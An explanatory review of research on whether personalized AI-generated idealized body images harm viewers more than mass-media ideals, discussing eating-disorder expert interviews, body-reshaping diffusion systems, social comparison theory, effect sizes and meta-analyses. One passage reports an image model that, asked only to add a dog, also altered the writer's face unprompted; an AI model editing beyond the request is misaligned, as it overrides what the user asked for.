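# Are personalized AI-generated images more harmful than the ideals of mass media?

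## The claim that personalized images do more harm

An image generator is an AI model that produces pictures from a written description, an existing photograph, or both. People can use one to make idealized pictures of themselves, such as their own face on a thinner or more muscular body, or an invented person of the same age, hair color and ethnicity who comes closer to a current standard of beauty. Some specialists in eating disorders suspect that such pictures do more harm than the models in magazines and on television. A negative body image is a known risk factor for eating disorders such as anorexia nervosa, bulimia nervosa and binge eating disorder, which are serious mental illnesses with elevated mortality. Whether these specialists are right therefore matters when deciding what companies should let their generators produce.

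In *From Symptoms to Systems* (2025), Amy Winecoff of the Center for Democracy & Technology, a civil-society organization in Washington, and Stanford researcher Kevin Klyman give the reasoning behind the claim that personalized images do more harm. They start from the mass media ideal, a standard of appearance that everyone sees in the same form. Before the internet, magazines and television promoted a thin, white, able-bodied ideal. It did harm, they write, but many people could dismiss it as irrelevant to their own culture or out of reach. The internet then brought a wider range of ideals, some of them closer to viewers' own cultures and bodies, and people who had felt untouched by the old standard may have become more susceptible. Generators extend this trend, because users can now make images of more perfect bodies that share their own height, age or ethnicity. In this report, generative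 personalization means using an AI model to make new content fitted to one person.

Winecoff and Klyman based their account on interviews of 30 to 60 minutes with 15 clinicians, researchers and advocates, whom they found through their own networks and then through referrals. They asked which uses of AI these experts considered risky. When experts knew little about AI, the interviewers explained the technology or used social media as an analogy. Winecoff coded the transcripts, she and Klyman sorted the codes into seven categories of risk, and the experts checked their quotations and commented on the interpretation. The study did not have anyone look at a generated image and report how it felt. Winecoff and Klyman state that they have no evidence on how common or severe the risks are, and they chose not to interview people with lived experience of eating disorders, partly to spare them distress.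 Their account is expert judgment about a mechanism, which is a good reason to test the mechanism but does not show the size of any effect.

The claim about images belongs to the study's category "creating thinspiration". Thinspiration is content that inspires or pressures people to become thin, often by extreme means. It can be text or pictures, including pictures of larger bodies that some people with a history of anorexia use as a warning to themselves. The only number in this part of the study comes from Erin McAweeney, a research director at the network-analysis company Graphika, who imagined people editing photographs of an already thin pop idol to make the idol even thinner and said, "That would increase the harm tenfold." McAweeney was speculating, and was talking about pictures of a celebrity. The passage on relevance and attainability names no individual expert.

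Winecoff and Klyman also argue that because a generator can produce endless variations, a user who wants such pictures can see more of them and dwell longer on the gap between their body and the image. This could happen even if each picture were no more harmful than a magazine cover. They add that communities promoting eating disorders already use AI tools, citing among others the Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group that has tested such tools.

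Later work has repeated the claim more than it has tested it. Wang, Chu and colleagues (2026), in *Safer for Whom?*, turned the seven categories into a grading scheme and applied it to three chatbots' answers to 97 questions from an eating-disorder forum. Another language model graded each answer by its likely effect on a vulnerable user. The answers were text, and the scores did not include users' reactions. Soman, Mishra and Chakladar (2026), in *When the AI Self Becomes the Ideal Self*, repeat the argument that AI images of oneself feel relevant and attainable. They searched two databases, found 624 records and kept eight studies. They classed one as a randomized experiment and another as a report of three experiments and a survey. The eight studies covered beauty filters, real-time video filters, body-scan avatars and cartoon avatars, so researchers had barely studied general-purpose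 image generators by 2026. Most of the evidence for or against the claim therefore has to come from neighboring fields.

### How a generator makes a personal image

The simplest way to personalize an image is to describe oneself. The user lists some traits, and the image generator produces a person who has them. The result is a self-similar model, meaning a person or avatar that shares the viewer's face, body or other traits. Developers train image generators on large collections of web images, in which idealized and sexualized pictures of women are overrepresented. Winecoff and Klyman point out that even a neutral description can therefore return a conventional ideal of beauty.

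Starting from a photograph gives a much closer likeness. The result is an idealized self-image, a picture of the viewer altered towards an appearance ideal by a filter, an editor or a generator. The main difficulty used to be changing the body while keeping the person recognizable. Most current systems are diffusion models, which learn to remove random noise from images and can then build a picture from noise in small steps. *DiffBody* (Okuyama, Endo and Kanamori, 2024) uses a diffusion model to refine a reshaped photograph. Strong noise destroyed the body's structure and the person's identity, but too little noise left flaws in place, so the method makes repeated passes with weak noise, first over the whole body and then over the face.

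*Odo* (Khandelwal, Kamath and Jain, 2025) describes a system that changes the body shape of a person in a photograph. The system first fits a three-dimensional body model to the person, with ten numbers that describe body shape and 72 that describe pose. Moving a slider changes the shape numbers. The system then computes a depth map of the altered body, an image that records how far each point lies from the camera, and a diffusion model paints a person to fit that map. A second network, whose settings stay fixed, supplies the details of face, clothing and background from the original photograph. Khandelwal and colleagues trained the system on 18,573 pairs of synthetic images, each pair showing one person in two body shapes. The bodies in its output missed the intended shape by as little as 7.5 millimeters on average, compared with 13.6 for an earlier method. They propose, among other uses,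 showing healthy body shapes in the treatment of anorexia and bulimia.

Face-swapping produces a similar result more directly. In *Does Personalized Nudging Wear Off?* (2026), a study of exercise videos, researchers filmed six people, each with a different "ideal body type", and put each participant's face on the body that participant chose.

Making these images no longer requires a research system. For Axios' *The body image battle is real in 2026* (2026), a reporter asked ChatGPT for a slimmer version of a personal photograph and received a recognizable likeness with no obvious sign of editing. A model can also idealize a photo without being asked. In *I Asked AI to Add a Dog to My Photo*, Smith (2026) describes a model that added the dog but also "improved" the writer's face. That is one person's experience, but it shows that a rule aimed only at explicit requests for a better body would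 miss some of these pictures.

Personalizing a feed is different from generating personalized images, though people often confuse the two. A social media feed or an advertising system uses an algorithm to choose existing content for each person, and hardly any of that content shows the viewer with a different body. This selection can still do harm. Winecoff and Klyman cite interviews in which people with a history of disordered eating described weight-loss advertisements that seemed to follow them around. But research on feeds mostly concerns how often people see idealized images, and provides much less evidence on whether an image does more harm when it looks like the viewer.

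### Upward comparison and its two outcomes

The claim is based on social comparison theory, Leon Festinger's 1954 proposal that people judge themselves partly by comparing themselves with others. In an upward comparison, the target (the person or image they compare themselves with) is better on the trait in question. *A Meta-Analysis of the Effects of Social Media Exposure* distinguishes two possible reactions, contrast and assimilation. In a contrast reaction, the viewer's self-evaluation shifts away from the target and the viewer feels worse, while in assimilation it shifts towards the target and the viewer feels better or inspired. *The Development and Validation of Measurement Scales of Upward State Social Comparison* (Yu and Cingel, 2025) associates contrast with shame, resentment and depression, and assimilation with optimism and admiration.

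Theorists disagree about how a picture that resembles the viewer should affect them. *The impact of social media use on appearance anxiety among college students* agrees with the eating-disorder experts. It argues that people learn more about how they measure up from a peer of similar age and position, whose life looks attainable, than from a distant celebrity, so falling short of the peer should hurt more. The psychologist Thomas Mussweiler's selective accessibility model suggests the opposite. In this model, people quickly guess whether they are similar to or different from the person they are comparing themselves with, then search their memory for facts that fit the guess. If they guess "similar", they find similarities, and their self-evaluation moves towards that person.

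*A social comparison theory meta-analysis 60+ years on* (Gerber, Wheeler and Suls, 2018) pooled six decades of experiments and found that contrast was by far the most common response. Priming people to think of differences was associated with contrast, while priming them to think of similarities produced assimilation, though very weakly. These results give little support to the idea that resemblance protects the viewer. They also don't show that resemblance makes contrast stronger, as the claim requires, and if anything the priming results point the other way. However, priming people with words in a laboratory is a poor substitute for showing them their own face on another body.

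Assimilation may be harmful in this setting. Thinspiration can by definition inspire people, and a person with anorexia may feel motivated by a thinner self-portrait even though the picture is dangerous. An experiment that measures only how satisfied people feel could record this pleasant reaction as a benefit.

### How to read an effect size

Researchers on body image usually report results as effect sizes, written d or g: the difference between two groups' averages, in standard deviations. The standard deviation measures how widely individual scores spread around the average. Suppose one group looks at idealized portraits and another at landscapes, and everyone then rates their body satisfaction from 0 to 100. The landscape group averages 50, the portrait group 45, and the standard deviation is 25, close to the 25.11 in *The Effect of body Positive Social Media on Young Women*, which used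 a scale of this kind. Then:

d = (45 − 50) / 25 = −0.2

The minus sign means the portrait group felt worse. If scores follow a bell curve, about 58 of every 100 people in the landscape group would score above the portrait group's average, compared with 50 if the pictures had no effect. *Effect Estimates, Effect Sizes, Confidence Intervals, and P-values* explains that Hedges' g is the same measure with a correction for small samples. Jacob Cohen, after whom d is named, suggested calling 0.2 small, 0.5 medium and 0.8 large. According to *Veterinarians’ brief guide to confidence intervals*, he warned against applying those labels too broadly across fields.

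To test whether personalized images do more harm, researchers must compare two harmful effects, and the difference between them can be hard to detect. If magazine portraits lowered satisfaction by 0.3 standard deviations and personalized ones by 0.4, the personalized portraits would have an effect a third larger, but the two groups would differ by only 0.1 standard deviations, or 2.5 points out of 100. *Calculating and reporting effect sizes to facilitate cumulative science* (Lakens, 2013) explains that effect sizes help researchers decide how many people to recruit. By the usual calculation, a study needs nearly 1,600 people in each group to have an 80 percent chance of detecting a difference of 0.1. A small experiment that finds no difference between personalized and impersonal images therefore rules out only a large difference.

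### The argument, premise by premise

Written out in full, the case for treating personalized images as the greater danger needs six premises:

1. Upward comparison with idealized images harms viewers.
2. It harms them more when the ideal seems attainable.
3. It harms them more when the person in the image resembles them.
4. Generated personal images raise both attainability and resemblance.
5. Personalization also makes persuasion stronger, including persuasion towards harmful behavior.
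6. The lower reach of personal images does not cancel their gain in potency.

Attainability here means how far viewers believe they could come to look like the image, which differs from how much they resemble it now. A viewer may look very like her sister but have given up on ever having her sister's figure, and she may find a stranger's "after" photograph attainable even though she looks nothing like the stranger. The fourth premise is therefore much safer about resemblance than about attainability. An edited photograph of the viewer is almost certain to resemble the viewer, but whether it looks attainable is an open question, since people can recognize their own face and still regard the body below it as a fantasy. When the picture shows the viewer, the comparison is also no longer strictly with another person, so self-discrepancy theory, which traces distress to the gap between the actual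 and the ideal self, may describe it better.

The premise about persuasion is somewhat separate from the argument from comparison, which would still hold if that premise were false. A picture could make a diet or a product more convincing without affecting body satisfaction, and the reverse is also possible.

How many of the listed premises the claim needs depends on what "more harmful" means. If it means greater potency, where potency is the harm done by one exposure to one viewer, the first four are enough.

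The claim can also mean that personalized images are more harmful for vulnerable people, which is closest to the experts' concern. Winecoff and Klyman warn that a system may look low-risk in aggregate and still harm a sensitive group. For example, if 5 viewers in 100 lose 20 points of body satisfaction and the other 95 lose none, the average falls by 1 point. With a standard deviation of 25, that is an effect of −0.04, which most researchers would report as no effect. An average effect close to zero in a general sample is therefore compatible with serious harm to a few people, though it is not evidence of such harm.

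Finally, "more harmful" can mean doing more total harm across a population, which also depends on how many people see the content and how often. A magazine cover may have a million viewers, while an edited self-portrait may have one. If each look at a portrait did ten times the harm of a look at the cover, it would take 100,000 looks at such portraits to equal the cover's total harm.

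## What idealized images of other people do to viewers

The first of the six premises has by far the most evidence. By 2002 psychologists had pooled 25 experimental studies of thin media images, and they have since done the same for social media. The size of the effect matters as much as its existence, because personalized images would need to have a larger effect to be more harmful.

The standard experiment has changed little. Researchers recruit volunteers, mostly young women and often students, and ask how satisfied they are with their bodies at that moment. They then randomly assign each volunteer to look at idealized pictures, such as fashion models or slim women on Instagram, or at something else, often landscapes. The viewing usually lasts between one and ten minutes, and everyone rates their body again straight afterwards. Because the assignment is random, the groups should start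 out alike on average, so researchers can attribute a difference in the final ratings to the pictures.

One weakness of these experiments is that participants can often guess the purpose. A woman who has just looked at twenty slim strangers and then gets a questionnaire about her own body may report the reaction she thinks the researchers expect. *Effects of exposure to bodies of different sizes on perception* describes a design that gives participants another reason to look at the pictures. In its first study, 90 women aged 18 to 25 spent 15 minutes on a memory task that used photographs of women. Every group saw the same women, but the researchers had altered some of the photographs to make the bodies look underweight or overweight. Participants who saw normal-weight or overweight bodies were afterwards more satisfied with their own size than those who saw underweight ones. A second study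 found the same in 96 women who were already dissatisfied with their bodies. Because the pictures were otherwise identical, the difference must come from body size, not the clothes, the poses or the mere presence of other people.

### Magazines and television

*The effect of experimental presentation of thin media images on body satisfaction* (Groesz, Levine and Murnen, 2002) is a meta-analysis that averages 43 effect sizes from 25 studies, giving more weight to more precise results. Participants' body image was worse after they saw pictures of thin models than after they saw pictures of average-size models, plus-size models or objects. The effect was stronger in participants under 19.

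*The role of the media in body image concerns among women* (Grabe, Ward and Hyde, 2008) combined 77 studies and found average effects of −0.28 on body satisfaction, −0.39 on internalization (how far a woman has adopted thinness as her own standard) and −0.30 on eating behaviors and beliefs. On a 100-point scale with a standard deviation of 25, an effect of −0.28 is a loss of 7 points. These averages mix experiments with surveys that only correlated media use with body image, and the type of study changed the result for some outcomes, so they don't isolate the effect of looking at a picture.

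Two later meta-analyses were more sceptical. Jackson, Ye and colleagues (2021), in *Have You Taken the A4 Challenge?*, give the main figures from both. The psychologist Christopher Ferguson reported in 2013 a correlation of about r = 0.07 overall and 0.26 among women who were already dissatisfied with their bodies. A correlation runs from −1 to 1, and for two groups of equal size it converts to d as follows:

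d = 2r / √(1 − r²)

Ferguson's figures then become roughly 0.14 and 0.54, with positive values meaning an increase in dissatisfaction. The other sceptical result comes from *Media Effects of Experimental Presentation of the Ideal Physique on Eating Disorder Symptoms* (Hausenblas, Campbell and colleagues, 2014). It included only laboratory experiments that measured every group both before and after the pictures, of which it found 33. The average effect was d = 0.03, which is practically nothing, but in people at high risk of an eating disorder it was 0.34.

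The two sides' findings are closer than their averages suggest. Both sceptical analyses found an effect in women who were already dissatisfied or at risk, and Groesz and her coauthors had also found a stronger effect in vulnerable participants. The two sides disagree mostly about whether the images affect other viewers.

Frederick, Daniels and colleagues (2017) noted in *Exposure to thin-ideal media affect most, but not all, women* that experiments tend to show small or null effects, although many women say in surveys that the media put pressure on their appearance. So they showed two samples, totaling 1,426 women, pictures of fashion models, bikini models or control pictures, and asked directly how the pictures had affected their body image. Most women reported an effect. Their answers record what women believe happens to them, but are weaker evidence of cause than a difference between randomized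 groups, because asking about the effect of a picture invites people to find one.

### Social media

*A Meta-Analysis of the Effects of Social Media Exposure to Upward Comparison Targets* (McComb, Vanman and Tobin, 2023) covers only randomized experiments, drawn from 48 articles with 7,679 participants. Three quarters of the participants were women, and the average age was 22. Across all outcomes, the effect of seeing idealized content was g = −0.24. The effect was largest for body image, at −0.31 (95 percent confidence interval −0.41 to −0.22), and was about −0.2 each for self-esteem, well-being and mental health. A drop of 0.31 is about 8 points on the 100-point scale. With a drop of that size, about 62 of every 100 people in the comparison groups would score above the average of those who saw the idealized content.

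Contrast was therefore the usual response, as Gerber and colleagues had found for social comparison in general. To prompt comparison, some experiments used pictures that researchers had tested in advance, while others told people to scroll through their own accounts as usual. McComb and colleagues found no significant difference between the two methods. They also point out that many studies never measured whether participants compared themselves with anyone. The experiments show that the content makes people feel worse, and comparison is the most plausible explanation, but researchers often only inferred it.

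*Social media, body image, and the question of causation* (de Valle et al., 2021) reports a much larger effect. In 24 experimental samples with 3,816 participants, idealized social media images lowered body image by g = −0.61 compared with content unrelated to appearance. In 14 samples that compared them with other pictures of people, the effect was −0.68. Both effects shrank when the researchers removed outliers but remained statistically significant.

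The newest meta-analysis of experiments, by Valerie Gruest and Nathan Walter of Northwestern University (2026), covers "fitspiration", posts that promote exercise and healthy eating through lean, toned bodies. It pooled 26 studies with 6,111 participants aged 18 to 33, according to the publisher's summary, *‘Fitspiration’ posts may do more harm than good for young adults*. Fitspiration led to more comparison, poorer body image and more negative emotion than other content. It also increased the motivation to diet and exercise. That extra motivation may be part of the harm. In Scientific American's *An Olympian scientist explains why online fitness content can be dangerous*, Gruest argues that the content encourages people to restrict food and train hard to reach a particular look, which can turn into disordered eating.

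Individual experiments do not always agree with these averages. *Inspiration for Perspiration?* reports two experiments, with 213 and 375 participants, in which young women saw images of athletic women, images of very muscular women or travel pictures. Neither experiment found a short-term effect on body satisfaction. If the three groups in each were equal in size and the true effect was 0.3, a simple comparison of two groups would miss it about 57 percent of the time in the smaller experiment and 34 percent in the larger. Both would miss it about one time in five, so the two null results are compatible with a small average effect.

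| Meta-analysis | What it pooled | Main result |
|---|---|---|
| Groesz and colleagues | 25 studies of thin media images | Worse body image, especially under age 19 |
| Grabe and colleagues | 77 studies, experiments and surveys | −0.28 for body satisfaction |
| Ferguson, as given by Jackson and colleagues | Studies of media and body dissatisfaction | r = 0.07 overall, 0.26 in dissatisfied women |
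| Hausenblas and colleagues | 33 laboratory experiments | d = 0.03 overall, 0.34 in people at high risk |
| de Valle and colleagues | 24 samples in social media experiments | −0.61 for body image, smaller without outliers |
| McComb and colleagues | 48 articles on social media experiments | −0.24 overall, −0.31 for body image |

### Why the estimates disagree

The size of the effect depends partly on what the control group sees. Suppose people rate their bodies at 44 after seeing thin models, 50 after landscapes and 53 after larger bodies, with a standard deviation of 25. Thin models then have an effect of −0.24 compared with landscapes and −0.36 compared with larger bodies. Using landscapes as the control also makes the cause of the effect unclear, because they don't show people. Jackson and colleagues point out that if one group sees thin models and the other sees household objects, researchers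 can't tell whether the effect came from the models' thinness or simply from seeing a person.

Gerber and colleagues found that people feel worse after upward comparisons and better after downward ones, by similar amounts. Experiments should therefore find a larger effect of upward comparison when the control group makes downward comparisons than when it sees neutral content. McComb and colleagues found the opposite, −0.16 against downward comparisons and −0.27 against neutral content, and called it surprising. The two sets of experiments may have differed in other ways, such as how many measured body image, the outcome with the largest effect. No simple correction for the control group would make all the studies comparable.

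Outliers can also move an average a long way. If nine equally weighted studies each find −0.3 and a tenth finds −3.0, the average is −0.57, nearly twice the effect that nine of the ten found. The results of de Valle and colleagues show signs of this problem. Their largest reported effect, −0.68 against other pictures of people, only just reached the usual threshold for statistical significance (p = .05), which suggests that the underlying results varied widely. Their estimate of −0.61 is therefore a poor baseline.

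Publication bias, the tendency of studies with clear results to be published more easily than studies without them, may also affect the average. To look for it, researchers plot each study's effect against its precision. Small studies should scatter widely but evenly around the average. If small studies with weak or favorable results are missing, the plot is lopsided. A method called trim and fill estimates how many studies would restore the symmetry, adds them and recalculates the average. In McComb and colleagues' analysis, it added nine studies, and the overall effect shrank from −0.24 to −0.18. The evidence of bias was mixed, because one statistical test detected an association between effect and precision but another found no asymmetry. Trim and fill also assumes that missing studies cause the lopsidedness, although small studies can find larger effects for other reasons. The correction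 applies to all outcomes together. If the effect on body image shrank in the same proportion, it would be about −0.23.

These problems make it tempting but wrong to subtract the figure for magazines from the figure for social media and call the remainder the extra harm of social media. Write S for the average satisfaction after social media images, M for the average after magazine images, and C₁ and C₂ for the averages in the two control groups. Then:

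(S − C₁) − (M − C₂) = (S − M) − (C₁ − C₂)

The subtraction gives S − M only if the studies have equivalent control groups and similar participants and questionnaires. The unit of effect size also varies between studies, because each study divides by its own standard deviation. For example, a loss of 5 points is an effect of −0.2 in a sample with a standard deviation of 25, but −0.33 in a more uniform sample with a standard deviation of 15.

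Two of the meta-analyses both covered experiments on social media, but their estimates for body image differed by a factor of two. According to *Examining the availability/findability of stimuli employed in social media and body image*, de Valle and colleagues finished their literature search in February 2021. McComb and colleagues made their last search that September. Comparing a meta-analysis of personalized images with one of magazine images could easily show a gap this large that had nothing to do with personalization.

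To compare the two media fairly, a study must randomly assign people from the same pool to one or the other. Cohen and Blaszczynski (2015) did this in *Comparative effects of Facebook and conventional media on body image dissatisfaction*, showing 193 female first-year university students thin-ideal images from either Facebook or conventional media. They expected comparison to be more strongly linked to dissatisfaction for Facebook, where the pictures show peers, but did not find that the type of image made a difference. With about 96 women in each group, an experiment has an 80 percent chance of detecting a difference between the averages only if it is around 0.4 standard deviations or larger, which is more than the total effect of idealized images in most of the meta-analyses. The result is evidence against a large difference between the media, but a modest one remains possible.

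For a general sample of young women, a reasonable working baseline is a drop in body satisfaction of 0.2 to 0.3 standard deviations, or 5 to 8 points out of 100, immediately after viewing idealized pictures of other people for a few minutes. The drop is smaller in the sceptical analyses, and participants who guess the purpose of a study may inflate it. When McComb and colleagues scored the quality of the 48 studies they reviewed, the two lowest-scoring items were hiding the purpose from participants and having enough participants.

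### Large correlations that do not measure cause

Some recent meta-analyses report much stronger relationships. *The association between social comparison in social media, body image concerns* (Bonfanti, Melchiori and colleagues, 2025) pooled 83 studies with 55,440 participants. People who compared themselves more with others online tended to have greater body image concerns (r = 0.454) and more symptoms of eating disorders (r = 0.36). *Social Comparison and Its Association With Disordered Eating Symptoms* (2026) covers 305 studies and 126,702 participants. Its average for disordered eating, converted to an ordinary correlation, is about 0.41.

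The formula for two groups converts a correlation of 0.454 to a d of about 1.0, three times the effect on body image in the social media experiments. But the studies behind this correlation measured people's existing habits of comparison and existing distress, without changing what anyone saw. A person who already dislikes her body may look for others to compare herself with, in which case the distress comes first. Perfectionism or bullying about weight could also increase both comparison and distress. The correlation could therefore be this strong even if images had no effect.

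Overlap between questionnaires may also inflate the relationship. In the 2026 meta-analysis, the relationship was stronger in studies that used a questionnaire on comparing one's body, eating and exercise with other people's. Someone preoccupied with food and weight is likely to score highly on both that questionnaire and a measure of disordered eating, partly because both ask about that preoccupation.

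The large sample does not solve these problems. With more than 126,000 participants, the estimate is very precise, with a confidence interval from 0.40 to 0.45 on the scale used for pooling, but it is still an estimate of an association. These correlations cannot serve as the baseline for the harm done by a picture, though they are useful for finding people who may need help, since a habit of comparison often accompanies symptoms.

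### Who reacts most strongly

The two figures from Hausenblas and colleagues, 0.03 overall and 0.34 in people at high risk, are compatible. If the effect was 0.34 for a tenth of participants and zero for the rest, the average would be 0.034, though the real mix may have been different.

Jackson and colleagues also found no average effect but a reaction among dissatisfied women. They randomly assigned 205 women in China to see thin women showing off their narrow waists as part of a social media trend, other thin women, or women of average size. The groups did not differ in body dissatisfaction afterwards. Among those who saw the trend, however, women who were generally more dissatisfied with their bodies felt worse after the pictures, even after the researchers allowed for how they had felt just before. The other two groups showed no such relationship. An experiment with about 70 women per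 group can easily miss a small average effect, so this one is better evidence that reactions differ than that most women are unaffected.

Other researchers have tried to identify the trait that matters. Heerey (2026), in *The impact of appearance-focussed social media and self-objectification on mood*, showed 20 TikTok videos to 323 women and feminine-identifying people and asked about their mood after each. Those with a stronger general tendency to see their own bodies as objects for others to look at (self-objectification) had larger increases in negative mood after thinspiration videos. Each participant saw every category of video, so Heerey could compare each person's reactions across categories.

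*Mérgező motiváció* (2026), from the Hungarian website Képernyőidő, describes a study at the University of Osnabrück in which 131 women aged 18 to 57 looked at 30 Instagram posts of slim, athletic women. A tendency to compare themselves with people they found more attractive best predicted whether the women felt dissatisfied afterwards. The severity of eating disorder symptoms did not by itself explain their immediate reaction. Screening for symptoms might therefore miss some of the people the pictures affect most.

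Age and gender have predicted viewers' reactions less well than the 2002 result for teenagers would suggest. McComb and colleagues found that neither changed the effect, though their studies included few men, adolescents or older people, which made differences hard to detect. Gruest and Walter found broadly similar effects across age, gender and body mass index. In Price and colleagues' study of thin-ideal images on Instagram, body image worsened at all ages and levels of self-esteem in the sample, which is evidence against the view that only a fragile minority reacts. However, *Does media literacy mitigate risk* cites experiments in which some viewers' body satisfaction stayed the same or improved.

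Together, the studies suggest that idealized images have a small effect on many viewers and a larger one on those who already dislike their bodies or habitually compare themselves with others. They provide much less evidence about people with a diagnosed eating disorder, the group that most concerns clinicians. McComb and colleagues excluded clinical samples from their meta-analysis.

### How long the effect lasts

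Nearly all these experiments measure how viewers feel within minutes of seeing the pictures. A brief drop in satisfaction can matter, but it is much less serious than an eating disorder, and the evidence is weakest on whether one leads to the other.

The best available estimate over time is a small correlation, about −0.08, between social media use and body image. It comes from de Valle and colleagues, who also pooled 10 samples with 5,177 people whom researchers had followed over time. This is hard to compare with the experiments, because "social media use" includes messages to friends and cat videos as well as idealized bodies. If only some of that use involves harmful images, total use will be a poor measure of exposure to them, and the correlation will understate their effect. The correlation may also overstate the effect, since people whose body image is getting worse may start to spend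 more time online.

Most of the immediate effect must fade. If a session of idealized images lowered a viewer's score by 0.3 standard deviations and the score did not recover at all, daily sessions would lower it by 2.1 standard deviations in a week. That is more than 50 points on the 100-point scale, enough to take an average person below zero. Nothing like this happens to the millions of people who see such images every day. But a small part of each session's effect could remain and add up over months or years, and an experiment that ends after ten minutes would not detect it.

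Some evidence suggests that the harm builds up within a single session. McComb and colleagues describe a 2020 study in which participants browsed their own social media accounts and rated the impact of each post. The posts had immediate negative effects that accumulated, and by the end participants' self-esteem, mood and life satisfaction had fallen. Gruest told Scientific American that many of the fitspiration experiments showed participants only about 10 to 27 images, which a person can see on social media in a minute.

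Over longer periods, repeated exposure may change what people want to look like more than how they feel on a given day. In *Body talk and the internalization of the ideal body image*, women who initially reported seeing more thin-ideal images had internalized the thin ideal more strongly four weeks later, even after the researchers adjusted for how strongly they had held it at the start. Because exposure was measured first, this is better evidence than a single survey, but it doesn't prove that the images caused the change, since women who were already becoming more interested in thinness may have looked for them.

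## Whether an ideal seems attainable

The second premise is that an idealized image does more harm when viewers believe they could come to look like it. Winecoff and Klyman treat attainability and relevance together, as if the two worked in the same way. Psychologists have often studied them separately. Their best-known finding is that people tend to feel better after encountering a high standard they think they can reach, which is in tension with the premise.

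Perceived attainability is the viewer's belief that she could come to have the body shown. It depends on how far she has to go, how much time she has, and whether she thinks effort can change a body. Realism is the belief that the picture shows a real person as that person looks. Relevance means that the viewer treats the person shown as a standard for herself. A viewer can easily hold one of these beliefs without the others. A news photograph of an Olympic gymnast is genuine, but most adults neither expect to have that body nor measure themselves against it. A retouched "after" picture in an advertisement for a fitness program is meant to look attainable even though it isn't genuine.

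### Inspiration and deflation

The classic experiments are about careers. In "Superstars and Me" (1997), Penelope Lockwood and Ziva Kunda, psychologists at the University of Waterloo in Canada, tested when an outstanding person raises or lowers other people's opinions of themselves. They had students read about a star and then rate themselves.

They first tested whether a role model's relevance matters. A highly successful teacher inspired future teachers, but a successful accountant had no effect on them, according to *How Do People Respond to Role Models* (Lockwood, 1998), a doctoral thesis that extended the work.

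Lockwood and Kunda then varied attainability by having first-year and final-year students read about a star student who was about to graduate. The first-years, who still had several years to do as well, rated themselves more highly after reading about the star, while the final-years, who had almost no time left, rated themselves lower. Students who thought their abilities could improve also responded well to the star, whereas those who thought ability was fixed responded badly.

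In these experiments, then, relevance determined whether the star had any effect, and attainability determined its direction. A rough formula, which is not Lockwood and Kunda's own, makes the consequence easier to see:

change in self-evaluation = R × (A − T)

R is relevance, from 0 to 1, A is perceived attainability, from 0 to 10, and T is the level of attainability at which discouragement turns into inspiration. Suppose T is 5. A viewer who rates attainability at 2 loses 3 points if the image is fully relevant (R = 1) and 1.5 points if it is half as relevant. A viewer who rates attainability at 7 gains 2 points or 1 point, respectively. Greater relevance therefore strengthens the viewer's reaction, whether good or bad, while greater attainability makes it more favorable. If a generated image raises both, as the experts suspect, the formula predicts that many viewers will feel better after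 seeing it than after seeing a magazine model.

In the thesis's two experiments, a relevant role model also raised self-ratings among participants with high self-esteem and lowered them among those with low self-esteem, who were less likely to believe they could become as successful. Low self-esteem is common among people with eating disorders. On this account, many of the people clinicians worry about should find an ideal out of reach and feel deflated by it.

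However, Lockwood also describes two studies in which people with high self-esteem reacted worse than others to someone who was clearly superior. In one of them, that person was an outstanding student. Lockwood suggests that a peer may be especially painful because the peer has already accomplished more than the observer can hope to, so there is no time left to catch up. An edited photograph of the viewer could have the same effect, since it shows a better body at the viewer's present age, but the viewer could also see it as how they might look in a year.

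This work may not apply to bodies, for two reasons. First, a student who believes that effort will improve her teaching is often right, but genes strongly affect body shape, and an ideal can remain out of reach however hard a person tries. Second, contrast is the usual response to upward comparison, so inspiration of the kind Lockwood and Kunda produced needs favorable conditions. Research on dieters can test whether pictures of thin bodies ever provide those conditions.

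### Thin models and people who diet

Thin models do inspire some dieters. In three experiments from 2002, Mills, Polivy and Herman studied restrained eaters, people who chronically try to limit what they eat to control their weight. After looking at idealized bodies, restrained eaters judged their own bodies to be thinner than they otherwise would have, a reaction the researchers called a "thin fantasy". When the second experiment strengthened participants' belief that thinness was attainable, the fantasy grew stronger. Because this experiment changed the belief itself, it is close to a direct test of the premise, and its result for self-image was the opposite of what the premise predicts.

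Tiggemann, Polivy and Hargreaves (2009) trace the idea of such a fantasy to Myers and Biocca, who in 1992 unexpectedly found that young women felt better about their bodies after seeing thin-ideal media. They proposed that a viewer may imagine herself as already thinner and more attractive instead of comparing herself with the model. In *Self‐enhancing effects of exposure to thin‐body images*, Joshi, Herman and Polivy (2004) also reported a favorable reaction among restrained eaters.

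These results are hard to reconcile with those of Hausenblas and colleagues, who found that the pictures harmed people at high risk of an eating disorder. The third experiment by Mills and colleagues may partly explain the difference. When the researchers made the expected reaction obvious, participants reported feeling worse after seeing thin models. Some of the drop in satisfaction in other experiments may therefore come from participants who guessed the purpose. But this can't easily explain why the drop is larger in vulnerable people, unless they are also better at guessing or more willing to give the expected answer. Restrained eaters and people at high risk are also different groups, though they overlap. A dieter who still expects to succeed may enjoy the picture, while one who has failed repeatedly may not.

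Attainability also affects whether people look at pictures of ideal bodies. *Body Ideals in the Media* (2011) describes an experiment by Silvia Knobloch-Westerwick and Joshua Romero with 169 young adults. One group received articles about improving the body through diet and exercise, and the other received articles unrelated to the body. The researchers then recorded which advertisements people chose to look at as they browsed. According to Ohio State University's *Study shows why people read magazines featuring envy inspiring models*, participants who disliked their appearance avoided pictures of ideal bodies unless the articles suggested that readers could look like that too.

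Avoidance protects people, because a picture can't affect someone who turns the page. If the promise that an ideal is attainable stops dissatisfied viewers from avoiding such pictures, they will see more idealized bodies, even if each picture is no more harmful than before. This supports a weaker version of the premise, in which attainability increases exposure. A laboratory experiment that fixes the number of pictures and the viewing time for everyone could not detect this effect.

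Knobloch-Westerwick later studied women who looked at real magazine pages over five days. The pages carried messages about how readers could come to look like the models. According to PsyPost's *Why women buy magazines promote impossible body images*, the study distinguished between women comparing themselves for self-evaluation, who would agree that the model was thinner than they were, and women comparing themselves for self-improvement, who would agree that they would like their bodies to look like the model's. Women who compared for self-evaluation were less satisfied with their bodies by the end and more likely to say they had dieted during the five days.

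That result complicates the division between discouraged viewers who give up and inspired viewers who diet, because feeling worse can also be a reason to diet. But the women chose how to compare themselves with the models, so those who noticed how thin the models were may have been the ones who began the week unhappy and already inclined to diet. The questions also asked whether a woman wanted the model's body, which is different from believing she could have it.

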